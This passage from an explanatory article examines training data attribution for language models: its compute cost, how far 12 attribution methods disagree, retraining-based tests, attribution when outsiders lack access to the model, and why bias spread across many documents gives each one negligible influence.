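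The test sentences and the training text also both come from OpenWebText. A random billion tokens is about an eighth of that corpus, so roughly one test sentence in eight should be in the training text. For those sentences, a high influence score might partly reflect a document's influence on its own words. An exact-match search would find the sentences to leave out.

Scoring a billion tokens with a Llama model of about a billion parameters takes 145 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. Using the smallest Pythia model as a stand-in and taking other shortcuts reduces this to 7.5 hours, and the selected tokens work about as well. Even at that rate, scoring the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2 would take about 34,500 hours.

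### How far the methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models. Each method uses one of four kinds of information: loss gradients, the model's internal activations, similarity computed by a separate text-embedding model, or shared words. For each model, every method ranked the same 1,000 training documents.

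Methods that used different kinds of information mostly produced unrelated rankings. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only between methods of the same kind. Scores from shared-word methods often reflected repeated phrases in the instructions rather than the task itself.

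This study didn't retrain any models without the top-ranked documents, so it shows that the methods disagree but not which is right. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) did this retraining in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on 2 million tokens of old books and had it generate text. Their method creates one version of the model that is more likely to produce a given output and another that is less likely to, then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two.

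They removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages chosen by each of four methods and retrained the model from scratch. Removing their own method's choices made the original outputs least likely, as expected if those passages mattered most. But they tested only four outputs, and the largest removal was 0.6 per cent of a tiny corpus.

A test in the same paper that takes less compute trains the model for one extra step on the top-ranked passages and measures how much the output's probability changes. For factual sentences, simple word matching did far better than TrackStar, a gradient-based method. For literary style, the new method did best once it could choose at least ten passages. The researchers conclude that stylistic influence is usually spread over many passages. In this respect, social bias seems more like style than like a fact with a single source.

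These disagreements matter when someone claims that a biased output came from Reddit. Suppose Reddit comments make up 5 per cent of a corpus but 40 of the 100 top-ranked documents. A method that matches words may rank the comments highly because both they and the output are chatty. A method based on the model's gradients might rank newspaper articles higher. An investigator who tried several methods could publish only the ranking that supported the claim.

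It would be more convincing to choose the method in advance, find Reddit over-represented, and then retrain without the Reddit text. Longpre and colleagues tried the last step, training without Reddit-linked pages, and toxicity changed only slightly.

Tracing an output to training documents requires access to those documents. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what outsiders can do when they have the data but not the model. A stand-in model gave useful attribution estimates only if it had the same general design as the original. When the developer of a commercial chatbot publishes neither the data nor the model, outsiders can only guess that an output came from Reddit.

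### Bias spread over millions of documents

Suppose a corpus contains a million sentences beginning "The nurse said that", of which 800,000 continue with "she" and 200,000 with "he". A model that copies the corpus gives "she" a probability of 80 per cent. Removing one "she" sentence lowers this by about 0.00002 percentage points, and removing a thousand lowers it by about 0.02 points. Together, the 800,000 sentences are the whole reason the model predicts "she", but each has the same influence, so any list of the hundred most influential would be arbitrary.

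Adding up their scores doesn't solve the problem. In the one-parameter model from the earlier example, the sum of the 800,000 scores implies that removing all those sentences would cut the probability of "she" to about 66 per cent, when the real figure would again be zero. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that, in general, summed document scores do not equal the effect of a group. They also note that text which helped a model learn something may matter little once the model has learned it, so a score calculated at the end of training can miss an early cause.

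A researcher who finds no influential document therefore can't conclude that the model introduced the bias. In this example, every document has a negligible score even though the model adds no bias ($M(P)-D(P)$ is zero).
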